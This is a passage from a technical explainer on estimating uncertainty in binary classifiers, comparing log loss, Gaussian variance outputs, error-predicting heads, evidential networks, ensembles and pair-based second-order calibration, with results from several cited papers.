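| 0.99 | 0.099 | −1.808 | 0.056 |
| 0.9999 | 0.010 | −4.105 | 0.001 |

Log loss cannot fall below zero, so improving a prediction that is already nearly perfect lowers the loss very little. Under the Gaussian loss, once the mean matches a label exactly, each halving of the standard deviation lowers the loss on that case by another 0.693. A network that memorises a few labels can keep lowering its loss this way for as long as training lasts. Programmers usually stop this by setting a minimum variance. Sluijterman and colleagues use 10⁻⁶ for their continuous targets, and on binary labels that minimum would still allow a loss of −6.9 on a memorised case.

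A designer can remove the redundancy by dropping the second output and computing the variance from the mean, as v = q(1 − q). If the software then treats v as a constant when it differentiates the loss, the slope with respect to q for a single outcome is

(q − y) / (q(1 − q)),

which is exactly the slope of log loss. The sigmoid multiplies it by q(1 − q), leaving the familiar q − y at the logit. Log loss can therefore be seen as squared-error training in which each case has the weight that its own predicted variance implies. Statisticians use the same construction, called quasi-likelihood, to fit models for which they know how the variance depends on the mean but not the full distribution.

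If the software differentiates through v instead of treating it as a constant, the slope gains a factor of 1 + (1 − 2q)²/(2q(1 − q)). This factor is 1 at q = 0.5, about 4.6 at 0.9 and 49.5 at 0.99. The minimum is still at q = p, but near-certain forecasts dominate training. A forecast of 0.999 for an event that does not happen has a log loss of 6.9 and a tied Gaussian loss of about 496, so one mislabelled example could undo the learning from hundreds of correct ones.

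### When the variance stalls the mean

The inverse-variance weighting that helped Nix and Weigend can also make the fit worse, even on continuous targets, where the second output carries information. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the sine wave 0.4 sin(2πx) with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network fit the curve in about 100,000 updates with plain squared error, but still had not fit it after 10 million with the Gaussian loss.

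The failure builds on itself. The slope of the Gaussian loss in the mean is (μ − y)/σ². Early in training the network fits some stretches of the curve better than others, and the variance output adjusts to match the size of the errors. If σ² has settled at the squared error, the slope is roughly 1/(μ − y), so its magnitude is 100 for an error of 0.01 but only 2.5 for an error of 0.4. Training therefore mostly refines the points the network already fits well. Seitzer and colleagues show that this amounts to sampling the poorly fitted points less often. In the sine example, the effective probability of drawing such a point fell to about 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻³ under uniform sampling.

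Seitzer and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each case's loss by σ^(2β) and treat that factor as a constant during differentiation. With β = 0 this is the ordinary Gaussian loss. With β = 1 the mean receives the same gradient as under squared error, while the network still learns a variance. They recommend starting at β = 0.5. The table gives the root mean squared error of the predicted mean on some of their test problems.

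| Task | Gaussian loss | With β = 0.5 | Squared error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 6.08 | 5.61 | 4.96 |
| Building energy use | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Yacht resistance | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 |
| Sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 |
| Robot pick-and-place | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 |

The remedy helped on most of these tasks, but it made the yacht predictions worse. Plain squared error was statistically tied with the best method on all twelve standard regression datasets, while the ordinary Gaussian loss was tied on only five. On the two simulated control tasks, the remedy predicted the mean slightly better than squared error did, and it also predicted a variance.

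Sluijterman and colleagues replied that developers had forgotten Nix and Weigend's original instructions. Nix and Weigend had warned that weighting cases by variance too early leads training into bad local minima. They had prescribed fitting the mean with a constant variance, then fitting the variance with the mean frozen, and only then training both. Sluijterman and colleagues reproduced the sine failure and fixed it with a warm-up period in which the network learned only the mean.

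They also explain the failure with a smaller example, in which 100 points are scattered around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and another 100 around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model has a single mean but a separate variance for each group. The Gaussian loss then has two local minima, one with the mean near 2 and one with it near 5, and at each minimum the model fits the other group with a large variance.

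A warm-up cut the root mean squared error from 8.87 to 1.00 on the yacht data and from 2.20 to 0.85 on the energy data. Penalising large weights separately in the mean and variance parts of the network reduced the energy error further, to 0.51 with a warm-up and 0.47 without one. Neither change helped on the Boston housing data. The two groups' results are hard to combine because the ordinary Gaussian loss gave an error of 1.22 on the yacht data in one study and 8.87 in the other, so the architecture and settings matter a great deal. But both groups found the same failure and could avoid it, which suggests that developers can manage it during training.

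*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that a network with a variance output should predict the mean at least as well as the same network without one. According to *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026), most of the published remedies add settings to tune and often make the mean less accurate. The paper instead estimates the variance from the internal representations of a network that has already learned the mean.

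On binary labels, a separate variance output introduces this hazard without adding information, because the predicted probability q already determines the variance, q(1 − q). Log loss avoids the problem because its slope at the logit is q − y, which grows with the error. Suppose an overconfident network outputs 0.99 for cases whose true probability is 0.7. Under log loss the average slope at the logit is 0.29, a strong correction. With a free variance output, the network can instead minimize its loss at that mean by raising the variance from the implied 0.0099 to the average squared error, 0.21 + 0.29² = 0.294. This makes the slope with respect to the mean about thirty times smaller, so the error does much less to correct the probability.

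Some researchers want this discounting when labels are unreliable. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) starts from the Gaussian loss because that loss gives less weight to examples with high predicted variance, which reduces overfitting to wrong labels. Kendall and Gal had earlier placed a normal distribution over a classifier's logits for a similar purpose. *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise* (2023) derives a classification loss with the same discounting effect and reports better robustness to label noise than recent alternatives on several datasets.

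Robust training is reasonable, but it changes what the model estimates. If annotators flip 10% of labels at random, an e-mail with a 0.99 chance of being spam has a 0.892 chance of being labeled "spam", and a model trained with log loss correctly learns to predict 0.892. To estimate the 0.99 instead, a developer has to assume something about how annotators make mistakes, because this can't be determined from the yes-or-no labels alone.

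### Heads that predict the model's own error

A more modest design keeps log loss for the probability and adds a second head, a small extra output layer, that predicts how large the model's error will be. The head learns from the squared errors (y − q)² and has no influence on q, or only an indirect one through shared layers. Its ideal output is the average squared error at each input, which rearranges to

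q(1 − q) + (p − q)(1 − 2q).

The term q(1 − q) is the squared error that the model would expect if its probability q were right. The rest of the expected squared error depends on how far q is from the true probability p. If the model outputs 0.9 and the true probability is 0.7, the head learns 0.25, while the model's estimate is 0.09. The difference of 0.16 is useful only for correcting the probability. Dividing it by 1 − 2q, which is −0.8, gives −0.2, the exact correction from 0.9 to 0.7. A developer with a good error head can fix the probability and then no longer needs the head.

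When q = 0.5, the head's output carries no information about the event's probability. The squared error is 0.25 whether the outcome is 1 or 0, so the head outputs 0.25 even if the event always happens. The output is nearly as uninformative when q is close to 0.5. At q = 0.52, an error of 0.01 in the output changes the implied correction by 0.25.

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* They compare any loss predictor with the model's self-estimate, which is the expected loss if the model's probabilities were true. A loss predictor's advantage is how much lower its average squared error in predicting the loss is than the self-estimate's. In the example the advantage is 0.16², or 0.0256. They prove that a loss predictor can have a sizeable advantage only if the model violates multicalibration, a stricter form of calibration that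 must hold within many subgroups of cases at once.

When losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a loss predictor with an advantage of α implies a multicalibration violation of at least α/2. Conversely, a suitable violation of size β makes it possible to build a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². That violation must occur away from the loss's blind spot, which for squared error is at 0.5. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several proper losses with blind spots in different places.

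Their stricter notion matters because a model can be calibrated overall while an error head can still learn something its output doesn't capture. Suppose the model outputs 0.7 for two equally large groups of patients whose true risks are 0.9 and 0.5. Overall, 70% of these patients fall ill, so the model is calibrated. A head given only the 0.7 learns an expected squared error of 0.21, which matches the model's own estimate. A head also given the patients' records learns 0.13 for the first group and 0.29 for the second. This difference in reliability is real, but a model that used the same records could have output 0.9 and 0.5 directly.

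That makes the head most useful to someone who cannot retrain the model or who has information the model lacked. Gollakota and colleagues describe a hospital that uses a purchased X-ray classifier and also has doctors' notes that the classifier was never given. The head may also affect training through the layers it shares with the probability output. Gollakota and colleagues compare this role to that of the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. The discriminator helps the generator learn but should have no advantage by the end of training.

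Gollakota and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on two datasets of bank customers, then trained four kinds of loss predictor on each classifier. The further a classifier was from multicalibration, the larger the loss predictor's advantage. The advantage was clear for support vector machines, naive Bayes models and decision trees, but almost absent for logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks, even within subgroups of customers. Because the datasets were small and tabular, the experiments do not show how large the advantage would be for a large language model.

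Developers also train heads to predict whether an answer is correct, instead of how large its squared error is. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) describes a typical version for classifiers with many classes. The head outputs the probability that the top-ranked class is right. Training uses log loss on whether that class was right, added to the classifier's own loss with an adjustable weight. *ALIEN* (2025) starts its head as a copy of the classifier's final layer, so that it initially gives the same uncertainty scores as the classifier, and then trains the copy to predict mistakes.

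With two classes, such a head estimates a number that the model already outputs, because a "yes" prediction is correct with probability p and a "no" prediction with probability 1 − p. The head is a second classifier for the same outcome, but it avoids the blind spot at 0.5. Where the two disagree, a developer can compare their log losses on fresh cases and keep the better one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the theorem of Gollakota and colleagues to models that may decline to answer. How well such a model ranks its answers from safest to riskiest depends on how well it can predict its own mistakes, and a separate head improves on the model's own predictions only where the model violates multicalibration.

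### A direct comparison on images

In *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained image classifiers and then tried to predict each classifier's loss on individual images. The plug-in method computes the average loss implied by the classifier's class probabilities, just as q(1 − q) is computed from q in the binary case. The regression method trains a new network to predict the loss directly.

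Vasilyev and colleagues used three networks of different strengths: a small convolutional network, a compact ResNet, and an EfficientNet pretrained on a much larger image collection. The results below are for predicting the loss of the weakest classifier, which averaged 1.30. The errors are measured against the actual loss on each test image.

| Method | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
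|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, the classifier's own probabilities | 0.96 | 4.06 |
| Plug-in, EfficientNet's probabilities | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Plug-in, EfficientNet's probabilities after recalibration | 1.71 | 5.13 |
| Regression, small network | 2.36 | 10.86 |
| Regression on a trained classifier's features | 1.09 | 4.07 |
| Regression, EfficientNet architecture | 2.77 | 15.10 |

The plug-in with EfficientNet's probabilities is far ahead, but part of its lead has little to do with uncertainty. A strong classifier usually predicts the right class, and the weak classifier's loss can be calculated once the right class is known. Someone with access to EfficientNet would use it to classify the images instead of the weak classifier. The fairer comparison is with the weak classifier's own probabilities, and the extra network gained nothing there either, since those probabilities beat the best regression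 by a small margin in absolute error and tied with it in squared error.

For the ResNet classifier, which had an average loss of 0.57, the gap was smaller. The best plug-in had a squared error of 1.40, a weaker one had 1.92, and the three regressions had between 1.83 and 1.89. Vasilyev and colleagues' conclusion that the plug-in consistently does better is too strong for this case, because a plug-in based on poor probabilities does no better than a regression.

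The plug-in's absolute error rose from 0.28 to 1.71 when Vasilyev and colleagues recalibrated EfficientNet's probabilities by Platt scaling, which refits a classifier's scores with a simple function. They suggest that this corrects probabilities for groups of images but can distort them for individual ones. Absolute error favours exaggerated predictions, so it could rise when recalibration makes overconfident probabilities more cautious, but squared error does not have that flaw and also rose, fivefold. The size of the rise is surprising, because a fit that minimises log loss can always leave the probabilities as they are. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result is weak evidence against recalibration in general.

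They also tested the estimates in a decision where a system either classifies an image itself or passes it to a human expert for a fixed penalty. The system should pass the image on whenever the predicted loss exceeds the penalty. With the ResNet classifier and a penalty of 2, the average total loss was 0.57 using the classifier's own probabilities, 0.68 using the regression, and 0.88 using the weak network's probabilities. A plug-in estimate therefore depends on the quality of the probabilities used to compute it.

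With ten classes, the loss depends on how the probability is divided among the nine wrong answers as well as on the probability of the right one. The plug-in can therefore be wrong in more ways than in a yes-or-no problem, where it needs only one number.

Vasilyev and colleagues found trained error predictors more useful when the target was continuous. They paired a neural network with a random forest trained to predict its squared error, and tested the pair on eight regression datasets with four different penalties for consulting an expert. The pair matched or beat a leading nearest-neighbour method in 30 of the 32 settings, and SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in option to decline to predict, in 27. A regression network trained on squared error doesn't output a spread, so only the error predictor could indicate when to consult the expert.

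## The case for stating uncertainty about the probability, and whether yes-or-no outcomes can teach it

A classifier's probability already determines the outcome's standard deviation, so the obvious use for a second output is to describe the uncertainty about the probability itself. Suppose someone has tossed a coin a thousand times and counted 500 heads, while a stranger has bent another coin out of sight and nobody has tossed it. A sensible forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, for the first because of the recorded tosses and for the second because they don't know which side the bend favors.

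The philosopher Karl Popper called this the paradox of ideal evidence. A thousand tosses are about the best evidence we can get on a coin, yet the probability stays exactly what it was when we knew nothing.

### How far one more outcome moves the estimate

The difference appears at the next toss. Treat the forecaster's beliefs about p, the coin's true probability of heads, as a distribution with mean m and variance v. Her probability of heads on the next toss is m. Her probability of heads on both of the next two tosses is the average of p², which is m² + v. After seeing one head, she should therefore give another head the probability

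(m² + v)/m = m + v/m.

One head raises the estimate by v/m. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used the term resilience for how stable a probability is as further facts come in. A forecast with a small v is resilient in this sense.

| Coin | Probability of heads | Variance of p | Probability after one head | Probability of two heads in a row | Value of watching one toss before an even bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
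| Tossed 1,000 times, 500 heads | 0.5 | 0.00025 | 0.5005 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| Bent, every bias equally plausible | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 |

The last column refers to a bet in which a player picks a side, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Without further information, the expected winnings are zero for every coin. A player who can watch one toss first should bet on the side that came up. This strategy gains almost nothing on average with the well-tested coin and wins every time with the trick coin.

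Defenders of the single probability rightly reply that v makes no difference to a single decision that nobody can postpone. A bet on one toss pays one amount for heads and another for tails, so its expected value is linear in p. Averaging that value over beliefs about p therefore gives the same answer as plugging in m. If a 30% chance of rain is enough reason to carry an umbrella, it is enough however well founded the 30% is.

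Stating uncertainty about the probability p matters when the decision-maker can ask for more information, or when several outcomes depend on the same unknown p. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee et al., 2026) simulates a clinic that can refer borderline patients to a specialist panel at a cost of 0.06 each. Some of these patients have a true risk close to 0.5, and others belong to hidden subtypes with a risk of 0.12 or 0.88. The average forecast is about 0.5 in both groups. The benefit of a referral before its cost is ½(1 − 2p)², so a referral loses about 0.06 in the first group and gains about 0.23 in the second. If p has mean m = 0.5 and variance v, the expected gain after the cost is 2v − 0.06, so the clinic should refer a patient when v exceeds 0.03. In the simulation, methods that corrected only the probability referred almost nobody.

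Error bars on a model's ratings could also be useful in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Suppose a model rates how good situations are by human standards, and a second system searches for the situation with the highest rating. The search tends to pick a situation that the model overrated. If 100 equally good options receive ratings with an error of standard deviation 1, the highest rating is about 2.5 too high on average. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. With error bars, the second system could discount less certain ratings before comparing them. Developers could also use the error bars to choose which situations to ask people about next, and to spot situations unlike anything in the training data.

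A single probability is a weak safeguard here, because a search that finds a wrongly high probability has also found wrongly high confidence. Ordinary error bars do not address all of alignment researchers' concerns either. They usually measure how much similarly trained models disagree, but researchers may doubt whether that training captured human values at all.

### Ensembles and evidential networks

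The most direct way to estimate uncertainty about the probability is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The average of their probabilities is m and the variance is v. Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute because it trains only one network, then makes many predictions with a random selection of its units switched off each time. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time and the data are plentiful, every network in the ensemble should output 0.51. The variance is then zero because only the outcome of the toss is uncertain.

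The members of an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) trained an ensemble on plentiful data whose true probability varied rapidly in one region and slowly elsewhere. The networks missed the rapid variation, but their estimated uncertainty there was still low. A Gaussian process, a method that starts from a probability distribution over functions, failed in the same way because its starting distribution ruled out the true function.

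Evidential learning trains one network to output a whole distribution over p. For yes-or-no outcomes this is usually a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1). Its mean is m = a/(a + b) and its variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). The parameters a and b behave like counts of ones and zeros. Starting from Beta(1, 1), under which every p is equally plausible, and observing s ones and t zeros gives Beta(1 + s, 1 + t). After a single 1, the probability of another is then 2/3. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, point out that starting from the limiting case Beta(0, 0) gives a probability of 1 and a variance of 0 after the same observation.

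The sum a + b indicates how much evidence stands behind the probability. With more than two classes, the Dirichlet distribution plays the same role. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) lists sixteen methods of this general type for classes, continuous quantities and counts. These methods are fast because one pass through one network gives both a prediction and the amount of evidence behind it. But the statistician gets a and b by counting repeated outcomes, and most inputs appear only once in a network's training data, so the network has to learn a and b through the training loss.

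### What one outcome per input can teach

One option is to apply log loss to the Beta's mean. The loss is then −log(a/(a + b)) for an outcome of 1 and −log(b/(a + b)) for an outcome of 0, so it depends only on the ratio of a to b. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) therefore have the same loss on any data set with one outcome per input, although the first represents ignorance of the probability and the second represents confidence that it is near 0.5.

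The alternative is to draw p from the Beta and average the log loss over the draws. This does distinguish between the two distributions, but it always favours the narrower one. For a fair coin the losses are:

| Predicted distribution over p | Standard deviation of p | Log loss of the mean | Average log loss over p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.289 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.109 | 0.693 | 0.719 |
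| Beta(100, 100) | 0.035 | 0.693 | 0.696 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The cause is Jensen's inequality. Log loss is a convex function of p, so the loss at the average p is never higher than the average loss over the distribution. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) apply this to a coin with N₁ heads in N tosses. The average loss is lowest when the whole distribution sits on N₁/N, whether N is ten or ten million. A network that minimised this average loss perfectly would always report complete certainty about p.

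Jürgens and colleagues found both defects in trained networks. They generated yes-or-no outcomes whose probability rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and fell back along a single input, then trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 cases, varying only the starting weights. With log loss applied to the mean, the networks ended with widely different values of a and b. With the averaged loss, a and b were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

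Most evidential methods add a penalty to stop this growth. A common one is λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the predicted distribution to the flat one, charged for every training case. For a single coin the best distribution under the averaged loss then has an exact form. If a fraction f of the outcomes are 1s, it is

Beta(1 + f/λ, 1 + (1 − f)/λ).

The result does not depend on the number of tosses. With λ = 0.01 and f = 0.7, it is Beta(71, 31), which has a standard deviation of 0.045. That is about right after 100 tosses but ten times too wide after 10,000. Choosing λ amounts to assuming that every probability is based on 1/λ observations.

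Setting λ to one divided by the number of tosses gives exactly the statistician's answer. With a network, however, nobody knows how many training cases are relevant to a given input. That depends on how similar two inputs must be for the outcome of one to be evidence about the other, which the data cannot determine without an assumption. Bengs et al. conclude that learning about the uncertainty of a probability has to be Bayesian, with a prior that influences the answer.

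Jürgens and colleagues propose a benchmark for evidential methods. They draw many fresh training sets, train an ordinary one-output network on each and record how the predictions at a given input vary. A good second output should match that variation. In their simulation, with 100, 500 or 1,000 training cases, the unpenalised averaged loss gave bands so narrow they were almost lines. A penalty of λ = 0.01 widened the bands but left them far from the benchmark, especially where there were no training data. Values of λ from 0.001 to 0.5 gave broadly similar results.

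Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an "uncertainty budget" that the network spreads over its training cases. Their theorem shows only that, for any population, some penalty weight gives the wrong distribution at some input, so another weight might still work. The coin calculation suggests that a good weight is hard to find because the right value changes with the amount of relevant evidence. The benchmark is also limited, because retrained networks that all miss the same pattern will agree with one another. They also concede that many applications, such as flagging unusual inputs, only need to rank cases by uncertainty, which evidential methods often do well.

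### Why no loss can reward an honest second number

These failures concern particular losses, and a cleverer one might exist. A short argument rules it out. Let a forecaster submit any distribution R over p and receive a loss L(R, 1) or L(R, 0), depending on the outcome. If her own beliefs have mean m, her expected loss is

m L(R, 1) + (1 − m) L(R, 0).

The formula does not include her variance v. A forecaster who is sure that a coin is fair and one who thinks it is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed both have m = 0.5, so every report has the same expected loss for both of them. No loss can therefore make the honest report the only best one for each of them, so no loss on single yes-or-no outcomes is strictly proper for distributions over p.

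Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) aim to prove a stronger theorem, that no reasonable loss is even proper. Under an improper loss, some forecaster would do better by misreporting. The theorem covers losses that meet either of two conditions, one of which describes losses that push reports towards flat distributions. For yes-or-no outcomes, this condition implies that some report has a lower loss than another whichever outcome occurs, so a forecaster who believes the second report should give the first. Penalised evidential losses behave this way, and they impose an infinite penalty on a forecaster who knows p exactly and reports that certainty.

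The remaining condition is that the loss on each outcome falls exactly when the report's mean probability for that outcome rises. The theorem is wrong in this case, because squared error applied to the report's mean meets the condition and is proper. The proof considers a forecaster whose mean probability for a 1 is a small number m, but who reports that a 1 is impossible. It assumes that, for small enough m, the decrease in her loss when the outcome is 0 outweighs the increase when it is 1. Under squared error, the false report lowers her loss by m² when the outcome is 0 and raises it by 2m − m² when it is 1, so it raises her expected loss by m² however small m is.

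The case against evidential learning holds despite that error. Losses on the mean are proper only because they ignore the spread of the reported distribution, and the shorter argument shows that none of them can be strictly proper. That argument also covers the losses that Bengs and colleagues acknowledge fall outside both of their conditions. They are also right about why the problem is difficult, since learning a distribution over p by the usual methods would require a sample of values of p, and a data set contains only 0s and 1s.

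### Two outcomes for the same input

The argument no longer holds if each input has two independent outcomes, because the loss can then depend on both. If the probability has mean m and variance v, both outcomes are 1 with probability m² + v, so subtracting m² from the frequency of double 1s gives v. For example, when each coin in a batch is tossed twice, 25% of fair coins land heads both times, compared with 50% of coins in an even mix of always-heads and always-tails. With only one toss per coin, both batches land heads half the time.

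The law of total variance shows how v relates to the outcome variance:

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + v.

The left side is the variance of the outcome for someone who knows only m. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part, which comes from not knowing p. The split is 0.25 + 0 for fair coins, 0 + 0.25 for the mix of trick coins, and 0.167 + 0.083 for the bent coin. The share of pairs that disagree is twice the first term, so a developer can estimate both terms by counting.

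Two outcomes for the same input can also be used to measure the error of an ordinary probability forecast. Suppose a model outputs q for an input whose true probability is p, and the two outcomes are y₁ and y₂. The average of (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) is (p − q)², because the outcomes are independent and each differs from q by p − q on average. With a single outcome, the average squared error is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), and the two terms can't be separated from the data.

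Statisticians know the same effect in counts as overdispersion. If k of n outcomes are 1s and all n share a p that varies from group to group, the variance of k is

n m(1 − m) + n(n − 1)v.

The number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin has variance 2.5. If a trick coin gives either 0 or 10 heads with equal probability, the variance is 25. This extra variance is zero when n = 1, so a single yes-or-no outcome cannot be overdispersed, but a count with no upper limit can be, such as the number of accidents at a junction in a month. If the accident rate varies between junctions according to a Gamma distribution, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, and Jürgens and colleagues show that single counts determine both parameters of the Gamma. They add that the fitted Gamma need not describe how uncertain a model is about the rate at one junction.

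Estimating v precisely takes many pairs. For coins with m = 0.5, the product (y₁ − 0.5)(y₂ − 0.5) is either 0.25 or −0.25. If v is small, the product's average over n pairs has a standard error of about 0.25/√n. If the coins' true probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1, then v = 0.01, and detecting this variation at two standard errors takes about 2,500 pairs. A standard deviation of 0.05 takes about 40,000.

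Pairs are also not always available. Two people can label the same photograph, but we can observe only one outcome for tomorrow's weather. A developer could pair similar days instead, but that again requires the assumption about which inputs count as similar. Other inputs have only one possible outcome. For example, a reliable grader always gives the same mark to a particular answer to an arithmetic question, so p is 0 or 1 and v equals m(1 − m). A calibrated probability then already expresses all of the model's uncertainty about p, and a second output would add nothing.

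### Training on pairs

Johnson and colleagues use ordinary log loss to train a model to predict a pair of outcomes for each input jointly. They then compare the model's probability of a 1 with its probability of a second 1 given that the first outcome was 1. If the conditional probability is higher, the first outcome carried information that the model lacked. Multiplying the difference by the probability of a 1 gives v, by the same formula that measured resilience above. They describe this as letting the model cheat by looking at one answer while it predicts the other, which doesn't help a model that already knows the probability.

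They call a model second-order calibrated if, among inputs that get the same output, the true probabilities have the mean and variance that the model reports. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs, so any method that produces calibrated forecasts of pairs also produces calibrated variances. The average squared gap between q and p then equals the reported variance, so for at least 95% of inputs with a reported variance of v, the gap is below √(v/0.05). If the reported standard deviation is 0.05, this gives a loose bound of 0.22.

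They also prove a guarantee for yes-or-no outcomes that does not require a calibrated model. An algorithm uses a separate set of pairs to compute how much to inflate the model's reported variances so that the intervals hold on average over new inputs. Earlier work showed that no method can give useful guarantees of this kind from single outcomes without assumptions about how p depends on the input. Their example of the pair-based intervals uses a million pairs.

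Johnson and colleagues' main test uses CIFAR-10H, for which more than 50 people labelled each CIFAR-10 test photograph. The test treats the share of people choosing each label as p. Every method had access to the same labels, but only the pair-trained models learned from two labels jointly. The table compares each method's reported variance with the actual squared error of its probabilities, both summed over the ten classes. In the harder version, they added classes and scrambled the middle of each image.

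| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, using q(1 − q) | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair-trained network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair-trained network with a Gaussian-process-style output | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

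The ensemble's spread stayed at 0.014 while its error almost tripled. Using q(1 − q) overestimated the error because it assumes that every photograph has one certain label, and some photographs are ambiguous to people as well. The evidential network did worst, but it was also the least accurate classifier, at 88.5% against about 94% for the others, so its poor result may be partly due to a poor fit. Pair training reduced accuracy little or not at all. It needed an extra penalty because the models sometimes produced negative variances when they overfitted the small data set.

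The same idea extends to text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", with two randomly chosen true replies to each. A true reply can have a low probability because many other replies are also true, so the probability alone is a poor guide to whether the model knows the digit. They divided the probability of a reply by its probability after the model had already seen that reply. A ratio near 1 means that seeing the reply barely changed its probability. For a calibrated model, the share of false replies is at most one minus the average ratio, and the measured shares usually fell slightly below that limit. The ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases reached about 10,000 after malformed replies.

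### Checking and correcting the second number

A developer who already has an ensemble or an evidential network may prefer to check and correct its variances. Ciosek and colleagues define a second-order calibration error for this. Among inputs with the same reported mean m and variance v, they compare m with the frequency of 1s, and m² + v with how often two labels for the same input are both 1. The error is the sum of the two average gaps.

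With a continuous output, hardly any two inputs share exactly the same report, and without further structure no amount of data guarantees a good estimate of the error. Ciosek and colleagues solve this by adding a little random noise to the two reported numbers before they are used. The noise makes the true frequencies vary so smoothly with the reports that a low-degree polynomial can approximate them. With n pairs, their estimate has an expected error of at most order (log n)^1.5/√n, and they prove that no method can beat order 1/√n. Increasing n from 10,000 to a million shrinks their bound by a factor of about 5.4, compared with 10 for 1/√n alone. The guarantee applies only to the noisy reports, and its constant depends on the amount of noise.

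The fitted polynomials can also be used to correct each report by replacing it with the estimated true mean and variance. Ciosek and colleagues tried this on a deliberately poor ensemble of 20 networks, all trained on the same 24 cases. Correction with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation between the ensemble's reported and true variances from 0.10 to 0.74 and reduced the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

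They then used real votes from crowd workers, 20 for each of 300 items about the weather, and asked which items an auditor should check to find disagreements between two new workers. Choosing items by the corrected reports found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items audited. The best method that corrected only the probability found 30.9, and a ranking that used the true values found 49.8. Ciosek and colleagues had built the forecasts so that neither number alone could separate ambiguous items from clear ones, so the result shows that the second number can matter a lot, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

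Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test that needs only one outcome per input. A model is "epistemically calibrated" if, among all inputs for which it outputs the same distribution over p, the frequency of 1s equals that distribution's mean. Hoarau proves that the spread of such a distribution contains no information about the outcome beyond the mean. He also gives an estimator of the miscalibration that converges to the true value as the data, the ensemble and the number of bins grow, but he gives no convergence rate. The number of bins can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

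The criterion is stricter than ordinary calibration, because forecasts with the same mean must come true equally often whatever their spread. But it does not test whether the spread has the right size. Hoarau restates it as a requirement that the distribution's variance equal the average squared distance between its draws and the true frequency. That average is the variance plus the squared gap between the mean and the true frequency, so the variance cancels and the requirement is only that the mean equal the true frequency. A model that outputs 0.5 with no spread for every coin in the trick mix passes, and so does one that outputs the widest possible spread. Given the argument about single outcomes, no test of this kind could check the size of the spread.

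In his experiments on the CIFAR-10 photographs, split into ten yes-or-no tasks, dropout and a closely related method scored well and random forests scored worst. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfect on simple artificial data that suited its straight decision boundary, but second worst of the ensemble and Bayesian methods on the photographs. These rankings are evidence about the quality of the methods' probabilities, but they give no reason to trust the size of the methods' error bars.

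### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

One of the main arguments for a second output is that it can warn about unfamiliar inputs. Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on artificial data with known true probabilities. Each case was a point in a plane, and the two classes lay at different but overlapping distances from the centre. Four methods used neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss meant to keep uncertainty high when data are scarce, an evidential network and Monte Carlo dropout. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models where the points of each class lie.

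Near the training data, all six methods gave fairly well calibrated probabilities, which improved as the training set grew from 250 to 10,000 points. With more data, the average uncertainty fell or stayed level for every method except the evidential network, whose uncertainty rose. A scientist who read that uncertainty as lack of evidence would have concluded that collecting more data had left them with less evidence.

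Almost all the training points lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre, depending on the data set. At distances of 80 to 1,000 units, most of the networks gave probabilities close to 1 with an uncertainty close to 0. The networks used ReLU units, which make their output linear in the input far from the data. The logit then usually grows without limit as the input moves away, and the sigmoid turns it into near-certainty. These extreme forecasts happened to match the true probabilities in the outer fringe of one data set but not in the other, where the networks' uncertainty was just as low. Replacing the ReLU units with bounded ones raised the uncertainty in only some runs.

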